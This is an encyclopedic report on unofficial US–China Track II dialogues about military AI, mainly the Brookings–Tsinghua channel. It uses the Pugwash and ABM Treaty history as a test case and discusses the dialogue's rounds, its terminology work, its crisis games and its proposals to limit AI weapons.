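# Track II dialogues on military AI between rival states

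## What a Track II dialogue is and how it is meant to work

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial policy discussion between people from rival states who do not represent their governments. Many of them used to, and some still have access to officials. Since 2019, former officials, retired officers and scholars have held such dialogues on how artificial intelligence (AI) should and should not be used in war. The longest-running known channel is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other channels include Europeans, Russians, Indians and Pakistanis. Participants have proposed that AI weapons not be used against certain targets, compared their definitions of key terms, and written joint papers on crises that AI might cause.

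A Track II group cannot sign a treaty, and governments can ignore whatever it produces. If the dialogues matter, it is because ideas from them sometimes make their way into a government's position or conduct, a process scholars call transfer. Transfer is hard to prove because the meetings are private, governments seldom credit outsiders, and participants have reason to view their own work favorably.

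### The tracks

The terms "Track One" and "Track Two" come from Joseph Montville, an American diplomat who wanted his colleagues to take unofficial peacemaking more seriously. In 1981 he suggested that if official diplomacy was Track One, the unofficial kind might be Track Two. Jones (2015), who recounts this in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, regrets that the unofficial work came to be called "diplomacy", because the people involved are not diplomats and cannot substitute for them.

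Track I means official talks between governments, and Track II means talks among people outside government. In Track 1.5, serving officials meet outside experts. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, apply the same distinction to US–China talks on AI. The categories can overlap. Officials sometimes attend unofficial talks "in their private capacity", and some outsiders are so close to their governments that the other side treats them as messengers.

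People have long disagreed about how many officials to invite. John Burton, a scholar and former Australian diplomat, developed the method in the early 1960s, according to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, a post from the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa. Burton thought it useless to invite officials because they would defend fixed positions as if one side's gain had to be the other's loss. He wanted "influentials", people close to power who did not make the decisions. A facilitator would help them treat the dispute as a shared problem but leave the solutions to them. Burton used the technique in a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore.

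Jones sees more merit in including officials. In the University of Ottawa's *Unofficial diplomacy*, he argues that Track 1.5 makes a dialogue more credible and its results easier to transfer. Both men have a point, and an organiser has to choose between the advantages of each approach. Officials give a dialogue a more direct route to government, but they also tend to recite government policy.

Jones warns that no definition covers every case. Some Track II groups prepare the ground for negotiations, others run alongside them, and some try to promote security between states without resolving any particular conflict. The military AI dialogues are mostly of the last kind, as their participants are trying to make a future war less likely.

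### What happens at a meeting

Organisers on each side first choose whom to invite. Before they travel, participants often meet officials at home to learn what worries them and which subjects would cause trouble. The talks usually follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Afterwards each side briefs its own government, if officials are willing to meet.

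The best-documented example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, show how carefully the organisers planned the apparent informality. A small committee chose the guests, often on a colleague's personal recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another the next. Participants wrote papers in advance and spent three to five days discussing them in a good hotel. The organisers set aside small rooms for impromptu meetings and arranged concerts and walks on the beach so that scientists from opposing blocs could talk privately.

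The group must also decide whether to publish. Pugwash kept its discussions confidential but circulated many documents. In 1958 it issued a declaration of its aims in Vienna. It also sent its proceedings and, from 1959, a quarterly newsletter to past participants and heads of state, in roughly 850 copies (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). A published text shows when an idea was put forward and lets officials quote it, but it also ties participants to wording that people at home may dislike. Publishing nothing protects participants from this but leaves outsiders with almost nothing to check.

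### How ideas are supposed to transfer

Carson (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, uses "transfer" for the movement of outcomes from unofficial talks into official ones. The simplest route is for a participant to enter or re-enter government and bring the idea along. Participants can also brief officials privately, if they find officials who want to listen. Publications can reach officials whom no participant knows personally.

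Vocabulary spreads more slowly. Officials may adopt a phrase or a distinction because it helps them describe a problem, and never learn where it came from. James Voorhees, a historian of the Dartmouth Conference, another series of unofficial US–Soviet meetings, distinguished direct influence on state policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. Kraft and colleagues use this distinction and judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may also have had direct influence. Indirect influence is more plausible, but it is also easier to claim, since almost any later change in opinion can count as evidence.

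Four questions help to test a claim that a dialogue influenced a government:

- Did the idea appear in the dialogue before it appeared in official policy?
- Does the official text or decision match the idea closely, or only in its general drift?
- Who carried the idea to the officials who decided?
- What else could explain the result?

Even strong evidence from timing and wording does not prove that a dialogue led two governments to the same conclusion. They may have reached it on their own because they face the same danger, and a dialogue that met beforehand will then look like the cause.

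### A test case: the missile-defence treaty of 1972

Around 1962 the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles near Moscow that could intercept incoming nuclear warheads, and it built 64 of them. The United States responded with missiles that each carried several warheads, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal, according to slides from Pugwash (2025). American scientists worried about this kind of arms race.

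They had two objections to anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs. First, the cheapest way to counter missile defences is to add warheads, so each side's defences would encourage the other to build up its forces. Second, ABMs could make a crisis more dangerous. A defence that could never stop a full attack might cope with the weaker retaliation of an enemy already hit, and that would give each side a reason to strike first.

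In talks with Soviet colleagues in 1964, American scientists argued that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) would fail against a determined adversary and would set off a race between offence and defence, and they proposed a treaty to limit them (von Hippel 1989, *Arms Control Physics*). In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which barred each country from defending its whole territory and allowed each only two ABM sites. The parties cut this to one site each in 1974, and the treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty's timing and content appear to support the claim that Pugwash influenced it.

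The most careful test of the rest is Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which draws heavily on *Unarmed Forces* by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Rani finds no evidence that the dialogue generated the idea. American scientists had reached their view independently and set out to persuade the Soviet side. There is much better evidence that they persuaded some of the people they met. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who knew him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between.

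Those smaller meetings seem to have mattered more than the big annual conferences. Participants at the 1960 Moscow conference first proposed a separate US–Soviet study group, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed this smaller forum to have any political effect. He gives Pugwash and the Doty group much of the credit for what he calls a "radical change" in Moscow's position on missile defence.

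The Soviet participants were well placed to carry the message because several had personal or institutional ties to the leadership, Rani notes, and the leadership was paying attention. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement reached political leaders. That December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the study group.

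There is less evidence, however, that the scientists influenced the decision. Rani reports very limited evidence that they appealed to Soviet leaders directly. Soviet secrecy may explain why there is so little, but the link remains unproven. The leaders could also have heard the same argument from American officials, before and during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that produced the treaty. Soviet officials did use the scientists' reasoning in public and in private, but they may have either believed it or found it convenient for negotiating with Americans.

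There are other explanations too. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted some kind of arms-control success. If his advisers had already concluded that missile defence would not work, he lost little by giving it up, and the scientists' warnings made no difference. But the warnings could have been crucial if some in Moscow still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes. Rani considers the two accounts about equally likely.

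Part of the explanation on the American side is that suburban residents objected to the US Army's plan to place nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. According to the Pugwash slides, Congress started listening to scientists who opposed the system only after the public became involved. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, also lists wider pressures, including the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and the Soviet memory of the Second World War.

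Participants' own claims need particular care. A draft memorandum of September 1972 to the presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which Evangelista found in the papers of the Soviet scientist M. Millionshchikov, traces six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Biological Weapons Convention. The memorandum summarised fifteen years of activity for the Academy's leadership, so its drafters had little reason to play down results. There is some better evidence for the test-ban claim. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises a review that cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited Pugwash directly, but he adds that he had not examined a detailed case.

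The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that repeated contact changed the minds of some well-connected Soviet scientists, who could then tell their leaders what they had come to believe. It is still unclear whether the leaders needed to be told. Rani considers the evidence of changed minds strong and the evidence of changed policy weak, yet treats the treaty as a probable big win for Track II. A reader writing a doctorate on arms control objected that a case chosen for its success reveals little about ordinary dialogues. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much a dialogue can achieve at its best.

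Even that best case may not carry over to China. Soviet and American specialists had few other ways to meet, whereas Chinese and American specialists have many, so a meeting on arms control is less special. Evangelista also leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that their Soviet counterparts enjoyed.

### The case against, and a reply

Official suspicion of private diplomacy is much older than the term Track II. In 1799, after a private citizen named Logan went to Paris to discuss relations with the French government, the US Congress made it a crime for citizens to deal with a foreign government without authorisation to influence a dispute with the United States. Jones writes that many of Montville's colleagues in the 1980s considered unofficial dialogues irrelevant or a nuisance, and a study of US officials almost twenty years later found that attitudes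 had changed little.

Sceptics reasonably object that people who cannot commit their governments can agree to almost anything, because none of them will have to carry it out. They can also go on meeting for years without anyone asking what the meetings achieve. CIPS, itself part of the field, complains that many organisers "trust their gut" and never spell out what a dialogue should accomplish, which makes it difficult to tell whether it worked.

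Propaganda is a greater worry when one government controls who may attend. The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash to promote its foreign policy and tried, with mixed success, to direct its delegation. Western critics called the scientists unwitting assets of Moscow, or worse. The organisers tried to protect themselves by inviting Western scientists from both left and right. According to Kraft and colleagues, they also broke with their first sponsor, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom much of the American public had come to see as pro-Soviet.

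Yet state control also helped ideas reach the government. Soviet participants were less free to speak than Western ones, but they may have had better access to their leaders. A government that watches its delegation closely learns what the delegation hears, and Evangelista suggests that a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported directly to the Soviet leadership. By contrast, according to Kraft and Sachse, some leading Western participants were political outsiders who struggled to reach their own governments.

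In a July episode of Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass asked his colleague R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, what he would say to people who doubt that outsiders can contribute. Edelman conceded that the dialogue's participants are not the government and cannot claim more access than official talks have. He said they can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rely on outside experts to scope out possible directions, he said, because they do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. He compared the arrangement to UN expert groups on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments can choose whether to adopt.

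This answers the complaint about authority well, because it makes the lack of authority the reason for meeting. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about propaganda, and it comes from someone with a stake in Track II dialogues. Deniability lets a government disown an unwelcome idea, but it also lets the government adopt a good one without saying where it came from, which makes results harder to measure.

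### Some terms from military AI

The Pugwash scientists argued mostly about missiles and warheads, which both sides could count. The newer dialogues deal with software, and the same weapon may be more or less automatic depending on how its operators set it up.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though official definitions differ. Decision-support software may sort sensor data, flag possible targets or recommend a course of action, but it leaves the decision to a person. In practice the distinction can be unclear, because an officer with a few seconds to judge a recommendation, and no means of checking it, may simply approve it.

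Specialists often describe the human role in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it uses force. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may work this way, since the crew would have no time to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. In this report, "human control" means that a person either makes the decision to use force or can stop it. US policy on conventional weapons speaks of "human judgment" instead.

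Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and carry their orders. AI could be used in any of these systems. A rule that only a human may order a launch would therefore not settle what information from software that person may receive about an incoming attack, or how long they would have to question it.

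## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since 2019

### Origins

In July 2019 CISS ran a special session on AI and its governance at the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua University hosted in Beijing. Afterwards people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Both sides thought that AI could threaten peace, and they held the first round that October. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account in January 2025 at a public Brookings Institution webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

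Others describe the dialogue's origins differently. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the meetings, said at the webinar that they grew out of a conversation he had with an unnamed "very senior leader" about the danger of an AI arms race. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, credit Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings. They add that CISS had been studying AI and national security since 2018. These accounts are compatible, though only Xiao's gives a date and a place.

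Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, gave two reasons for it at the webinar. The first was fear of an arms race, which could eventually push the two countries into a war that neither wanted. By 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players, had persuaded many of them that AI was improving much faster than expected. The two governments had little trust in each other and communicated very little about AI, and Meserole and his colleagues worried that each side would misread what the other was building.

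His second reason was a theory about how norms spread. He said the useful norms on nuclear non-proliferation emerged between two powers first and then "percolated out" to everyone else. If the two leading AI powers could agree on something, other countries might follow. Meserole said in 2025 that there was some evidence for this theory but did not say what it was. If he meant the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi had made two months earlier, it shows only that the two powers could agree, not that other countries would follow.

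Xiao said the Chinese side also wanted a channel of communication and hoped to build understanding and trust. She said the governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly, so think tanks should do the research first. Her aim is easier to meet than Meserole's, since the research could be useful even if the experts never agreed on a norm.

### The rounds

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two institutions had held fourteen rounds by June 2026. The latest was in February 2026. Most of the dates below come from notices that CISS posted after the meetings.

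| Round | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Not stated |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice |
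| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich |

Later CISS notices date the third round to 31 October 2020, but CISS (2020) described the meeting in a notice dated 30 October, so the earlier dates must be right. The seventh round appears only in passing, in a CISS notice about a working group that the round had created.

*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by the Brookings Institution in April 2024, says the sides met regularly "in neutral countries". However, the first round was in Beijing, and some later rounds were in Germany and Italy, which are American allies. Colin Kahl, who has led the US delegation in recent years, used the more accurate term "third countries". None of the rounds with a known location took place in the United States. Four were in Munich, all in February, when many people who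 work on international security are in the city for its annual conference.

### Leadership and money

Fu Ying and Allen chaired the dialogue at first and opened its online rounds together. Allen was still chairing the American side in April 2022. By the eighth round, in Milan, Kahl was giving the American speech. He had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration until that summer. Xiao took on a larger public role on the Chinese side, although Fu returned to speak in Munich in 2025.

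Under the chairs, each team had a project lead. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, led the American team. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua, led the Chinese team in 2020, and Zhu Qichao of China's National University of Defense Technology had taken over by October 2021. Hass and Xiao were still involved in 2026, so each side had someone who remembered what the other had said years earlier.

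The money came from Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. CISS also named Minderoo as a host of the Milan round. Forrest has his own cause, which he sums up as "no harm to citizens", and he gave closing remarks at the 2025 Munich round. Kahl, introducing Forrest at the webinar, stressed that Brookings was independent and that speakers' views were their own.

### Working method

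Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos explaining how it understood a subject. Meserole thought the most valuable were about how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that Chinese engineers do not understand these failures, they may expect China to field unsafe weapons quickly, and then feel pressure to skip safeguards themselves. Chinese officers could reason the same way. A memo showing that the other side understands the problem makes it harder to argue for skipping safeguards, and Meserole believed the memos had helped answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready.

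That seems plausible, but a memo by scholars shows only what the scholars understand. To restrain anyone, it would have to reach officials and convince them that the people building the other side's weapons thought the same way. According to Xiao and Zhu, both think tanks did invite official observers, send summary reports to government departments and tell their governments how the project was going. The observers also bring the dialogue closer to Track 1.5 than the Track II label suggests.

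The teams did much of their work between rounds. Before the third round, small groups studied separate questions and exchanged their findings. The Chinese side drew on a pool of more than twenty experts, who held their own internal meetings and did not all attend every round. When the teams met in person, the organisers left time for dinners and private conversations. Meserole admitted that this sounds very basic but considered it one of the main ways the teams built trust.

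The teams also agreed at the start to stay out of public view for a while, which Meserole said took pressure off the conversation. Brookings added in 2024 that discretion would help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. The wait before they published anything was shorter than the few years Meserole recalled. CISS publicly described the third round and its agenda in October 2020. On 18 December, fourteen months after the first round, experts from both sides presented preliminary results at a forum at Tsinghua, according to CISS (2021).

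After that the dialogue was publicly known, but details were slow to appear. At the sixth round the participants agreed to publish their results "in due course", and at the eighth they promised a joint report, also "in due course". CISS published a short interim report of its own, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, in April 2024. The teams' glossary followed that August.

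### From weapons to words

The first rounds dealt with the weapons themselves. By October 2020 the groups had studied which zones to put off limits to AI weapons, how to keep attacks proportionate, how people should supervise the weapons, and how to limit the data used to train them. This agenda followed from the founders' fear of an arms race and led to the proposals the two sides published that December. In the third round, participants agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law and that a person should supervise them throughout. They also wanted the two countries to set up a way to manage crises caused by AI.

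These principles were broad and left much open, as the next rounds showed. At the sixth round, according to CISS (2022), everyone accepted that the use of force must comply with international law. But the two countries might interpret compliance differently, and might also disagree about who was responsible when something went wrong. Similarly, two delegations can both promise human supervision of autonomous weapons while disagreeing about which weapons are autonomous.

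So the experts turned to terminology. They spent one of the two sessions of the fifth round, in October 2021, comparing how each country used key terms in its internal discussions. At the sixth round they compared definitions of lethal autonomous weapons, and at the seventh they created a working group on terminology. The group first met online in August 2023, and in September it discussed 25 entries that appeared on both sides' lists (CISS 2023). Xiao said a joint glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, had published it in 2022 after about ten years of difficult discussion.

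Politics may have played a part too, since terminology was a safer subject than either army's plans. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the dialogue through the working group, said that as substantive talks between the countries became increasingly difficult, terminology still gave the experts some common ground. When they discussed "meaningful human control", for example, they tried to work out why each country understood the phrase as it did. She saw this as a way to find out where the two sides perceived risk differently.

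Xiao and Zhu reported that the two sides still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The distinction matters for arms control because a rule limiting one may not cover the other. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who took part in the dialogue, said in 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI but that the participants were still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

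### Rehearsing a crisis

The experts worked on crises alongside the definitions. They used invented scenarios because there were few real cases of AI in warfare to study. At the fifth round they discussed five short scenarios in which AI or autonomous systems caused a conflict to escalate. Later scenarios covered autonomous weapons, with and without lethal force, and intelligent systems in space and the deep ocean. The two sides took turns writing them.

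Schneider, who designed many of the American scenarios, said that hypotheticals helped people depart from their talking points. She had wondered whether the group was ready to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, and found that it was. The teams later moved from discussing scenarios to playing games. When they met in person, Chinese and American experts joined the same team to deal with an accidental escalation. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident.

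Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who played the games, said they showed him both the appeal of AI on a battlefield, where it quickly supplies better information, and the uncertainty that could make a conflict worse. Almost all the players stressed the need to keep a human in the loop. Schneider's games focused on dangers that both countries share, so the players' views are better evidence of what experts think when they are trying to avoid an accident than of what a government would do if AI offered it an advantage in a war it had chosen to fight.

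The games also showed that Americans and Chinese often considered different dangers worth a scenario, and Schneider learned from these differences. The teams found it harder to turn the results into confidence-building measures. In the sixth round they concluded that they first needed to agree on rules for using autonomous weapons, which was a more difficult task. Two years later Xiao and Zhu still called the work on confidence-building measures "exploratory", and said falling trust, military confrontation and technological competition had made its prospects more uncertain.

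### Advanced AI and non-state actors

The dialogue began before ChatGPT, when military AI mostly meant systems built for one task, such as guiding a missile. In 2023 companies began competing hard to build large language models, general-purpose systems trained mainly on text. The Milan round that September included scenarios on large language models and drone swarms, and participants discussed how to prevent soldiers from relying too much on algorithms, according to CISS (2023). Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, an American company that builds such models, moderated the session. In Bali the next June he spoke about the prospects of AI companies in the two countries. CISS (2024) reported that participants there also discussed the new official talks on AI and how the think tanks could contribute ideas to those talks.

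The later rounds focused less on the battlefield. In Venice in October 2024, the experts discussed AI-generated disinformation and catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including in armed conflict, according to CISS (2024). At the 2025 Munich round, they compared more than twenty terms for AI risks and discussed how to sort risks into tiers. The meeting also included an exercise on AI in command and decision-making systems, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025).

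Participants also disagreed about the new subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can match or surpass human cognitive abilities. Hass had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about how soon it would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all. Dong offered a philosophical explanation, that Chinese thought treats intelligence as something people build up endlessly through experience, while Western thought leaves more room for absolute knowledge. She also gave a practical one, that Chinese start-ups need to make money quickly and so concentrate on applications. The practical explanation is easier to believe, because Xiao told the same webinar that Chinese experts were themselves fiercely divided over AGI, which would be surprising if the scepticism came from a shared philosophical tradition.

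Schneider argued that whether a system counts as AGI matters less than whether leaders believe it does, because that belief will affect how much they let it decide. This connects advanced AI to the dialogue's original concern, since a government that overestimates a system might let it make decisions about war that it cannot make well.

By the Dubai round of November 2025, the experts were also running exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. They discussed "loss of control", in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and returned to AI and nuclear weapons in light of the Biden–Xi statement (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). The Munich round of February 2026 again covered loss of control and misuse by non-state actors, and added alignment (making AI systems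 behave as people intend) and biological security (CISS, 2026).

Concern about misuse by outsiders dated back to at least 2020, when participants mentioned the illegal spread of AI technology. The CISS interim report of 2024 listed hackers and terrorists among the main risks. More capable models made this concern more urgent. Xiao wrote in 2026 that small groups or individuals might gain biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. She also worried that a government might mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack by its rival. On the Brookings podcast of July 2026, David Edelman said that both countries feared malicious use of AI by non-state actors in cyberattacks and biology.

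The change probably also has a political reason. A government can agree to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists without giving up any of its own weapons, so rivals can discuss this more easily than which targets should be off limits. The experts risk drifting towards problems they can agree on and neglecting the harder military ones, but the return to nuclear questions in Dubai suggests that they had not done so entirely.

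### The pandemic and bad relations

The participants had met only twice when the pandemic stopped travel. The next four rounds took place online over about eighteen months. Meserole thought the two early meetings had been a great advantage because the participants already knew one another when the talks moved online.

Politics was a more lasting problem. Xiao said that the dialogue became harder as the United States imposed more sanctions. She and Zhu wrote that the teams nevertheless kept up two dialogues a year even when relations were at their lowest. The teams held three rounds in 2022 and 2023 combined, one short of that pace, and almost eighteen months separated the sixth from the eighth. In that interval, China suspended several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The US Air Force later shot down a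 Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying. Both events strained relations, but no participant has blamed either for the slower pace.

The pace recovered, with three rounds in 2024, although nine months passed between the two rounds of 2025. The meetings also grew, from more than twenty participants in October 2021 to more than forty in February 2026.

Participants have been fairly frank about the dialogue's limited and uneven progress. Xiao and Zhu wrote in 2024 that discussions moved "haltingly". In 2025, Xiao said the experts had achieved their original aims of mutual understanding and trust, but that tension between the countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". Hass called progress "very jagged" in 2026, saying that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become more productive.

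Xiao and Edelman explain the dialogue's survival differently. Xiao stresses the trust that grew among the experts. Edelman says that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues and that the dialogue depends on "mutual interest". Both can be right, since Xiao was describing the experts and Edelman their governments. But the experts still have to persuade their governments, and the dialogue's survival is not evidence that they have.

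## The proposed no-go areas for AI weapons

On 17 December 2020, after the first three rounds, *Noema*, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, published *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), which contains an essay by each chair and a short joint introduction. The essays describe a search for limits, a few principles that both teams accepted, and some proposals from the Chinese side. The idea that the dialogue proposed "no-go areas" for AI weapons comes largely from these essays, but neither names a target, place or kind of data that should be off-limits to such weapons.

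Some experts want to ban every weapon that can identify and kill people on its own. Fu thought countries would not agree to that soon, and that the military use of AI was "all but inevitable", so the teams looked for limits instead. No-go areas are a compromise in which countries keep their AI weapons but agree on where and how not to use them.

### Four items, mostly questions

Allen listed what the teams had discussed:

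- **Off-limits targets.** Do AI weapons need new limits on what they may attack, and should there be "AI-free zones" where nobody uses them?
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can countries use both to prevent a conflict from escalating by accident?
- **Off-limits data.** Should there be limits on the data used to train AI weapons, and should countries agree not to corrupt each other's?
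- **Norm-building.** What should the United States and China do to develop international norms and reduce risks?

He then reported that both teams had affirmed that the use of AI weapons should comply with international law, that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the talks should continue. He added that these were the views of the experts and not necessarily of their governments.

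Fu's account of the agreement is broader than Allen's. She wrote that both sides accepted the need for "restraint in the military field", which is not among Allen's three points. She then called on countries to prohibit certain decision-support systems and to limit the damage from AI strikes. She did not say who had agreed to these two demands, but a reader could easily take them for joint conclusions because they come right after one.

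| Point | Fu's essay | Allen's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with international law | Argues for it | Both teams affirmed it |
| Human oversight or control | Wants a threshold for human involvement | Both teams affirmed it |
| Further dialogue | Calls for official talks | Both teams affirmed it |
| Military restraint | Both sides agreed | Not listed |
| Ban on some decision-support systems | Stated, without saying who agreed | Not mentioned |
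| Research on explainable AI, and more testing | Not mentioned | Both teams agreed |
| Five levels of weapon autonomy | A Chinese proposal | Not mentioned |
| Particular targets, zones or data to put off limits | None named | None named |

The two accounts are compatible, since Allen also wanted "boundaries around acceptable uses". Probably both teams favoured restraint in general and Allen listed only the points they had agreed on. Without a joint record of the results, outsiders cannot be sure.

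Accounts of the human role differ more. Allen's word "appropriate" leaves open how much oversight a weapon needs. In its notice after the third round, CISS described a person supervising the weapons throughout. Gardels, *Noema*'s editor, described a shared concern with keeping human commanders "always in the loop" when he introduced the essays in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles while its crew watches could satisfy Allen's wording, and perhaps the notice's, but not Gardels's.

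Even on law, where they broadly agreed, Allen and Fu differed in some ways. Allen stressed distinction, the rule that forces must tell civilians from fighters, and proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. Fu also wanted to limit harm to civilians, but she began with the UN Charter and the rule that a country's self-defense must be proportionate to the attack against it. A state that answered a border skirmish by sinking an enemy fleet might harm no civilians and still break that rule. On responsibility, Allen wrote of the people who develop and operate the weapons, while Fu reported that the Chinese experts in particular wanted states to accept legal responsibility. A treaty could include both kinds of responsibility, but they would lead to different remedies after an accident.

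### Targets

The law of war already protects civilians, hospitals and schools from deliberate attack by any weapon, unless an enemy uses them for military purposes. An agreement that AI weapons must not attack them would mostly repeat existing law. It would add something only if it covered targets that an army may lawfully attack, such as a radar that warns of nuclear missiles or a power station that supplies both a base and a city.

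If the two countries agreed to keep AI weapons away from such power stations, a violation would be an attack in which software selected the station or guided the weapon to it, depending on the rule's wording. The victim would see the damage but might be unable to find out what part software had played. The attacker could also lawfully destroy the station with an ordinary missile, so the agreement would not make the people who depend on it much safer.

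The case for a separate rule therefore has to rest on a danger peculiar to AI. The one Fu offered is that technical defects may make it hard for an attacker to confine a strike to its intended range. That is a good reason to keep unreliable weapons away from targets where a small error would be disastrous, such as anything near a nuclear site, but it would weaken as the weapons improved. The rule would also require each military to give up some of its fastest means of attacking the targets it values most.

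### Zones

Allen did not say where an AI-free zone might be. In a paper published a month later by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz suggested that countries could keep autonomous systems out of demilitarised zones, airliner routes, areas with overlapping territorial claims, or other countries' exclusive economic zones (CNAS 2021). They wanted to avoid unplanned encounters that could start a conflict or endanger civilians.

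They also saw why governments would resist. An incident would often be most dangerous in places that two countries both claim, and a country that agrees to keep some of its forces out may seem to weaken its claim or its right to sail there. In the South China Sea, for example, China would have to accept limits in waters it considers its own, and the United States in waters where it insists on freedom of navigation. They thought zones would work best where the rivals already acknowledge a dispute and have arrangements for avoiding clashes.

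Existing law does little to establish such zones. It restricts entry into another country's airspace and coastal waters, whether or not the craft is autonomous, but no general rule keeps autonomous vessels off the high seas. A zone would therefore require a new commitment, and the parties would have to decide what it excluded. A zone free of all AI would exclude even crewed ships that use AI to sort sensor data. A zone free of autonomous weapons would exclude less, but an observer cannot tell from outside whether a drone is choosing its own course or being steered by a remote pilot.

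Excluding all uncrewed craft would be cruder but much easier to check. CNAS (2024) later asked whether countries should restrict uncrewed systems, or only armed ones, in particular areas. A full exclusion would also stop each military from using remotely piloted drones there, including those used only for surveillance. That seems a lot to give up, though each side could at least see the other's violations.

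### Five levels of autonomy

The Chinese team proposed grading weapons by how much they do without a person. Fu gave five possible levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. She hoped clear levels would help countries identify the human role and manage the weapons better. The last four names match those engineers use for self-driving cars, where "conditional" automation means the car drives itself but a person may have to take over. Fu did not define the levels for weapons.

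Suppose the ship's gun has four settings. In the first, which is probably semi-automated, the software tracks an incoming missile but a sailor aims and fires. In the second, which looks partially automated, the software aims and waits for the sailor's approval. In the third, the software fires after five seconds unless the sailor stops it. That could be conditional or high automation, depending on whether a sailor who has five seconds to object is really in charge. In the fourth, which is probably fully automated, the software fires at any fast object heading for the ship, and nobody watches.

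Turning a switch can therefore move the gun from one end of the scale to the other. A treaty against fully automated weapons could ban every gun that has the fourth setting, but navies would then lose a defence against attacks too fast or numerous for a crew to handle. It could instead ban only the use of that setting, but the other side could not tell from a distance which setting the crew had chosen.

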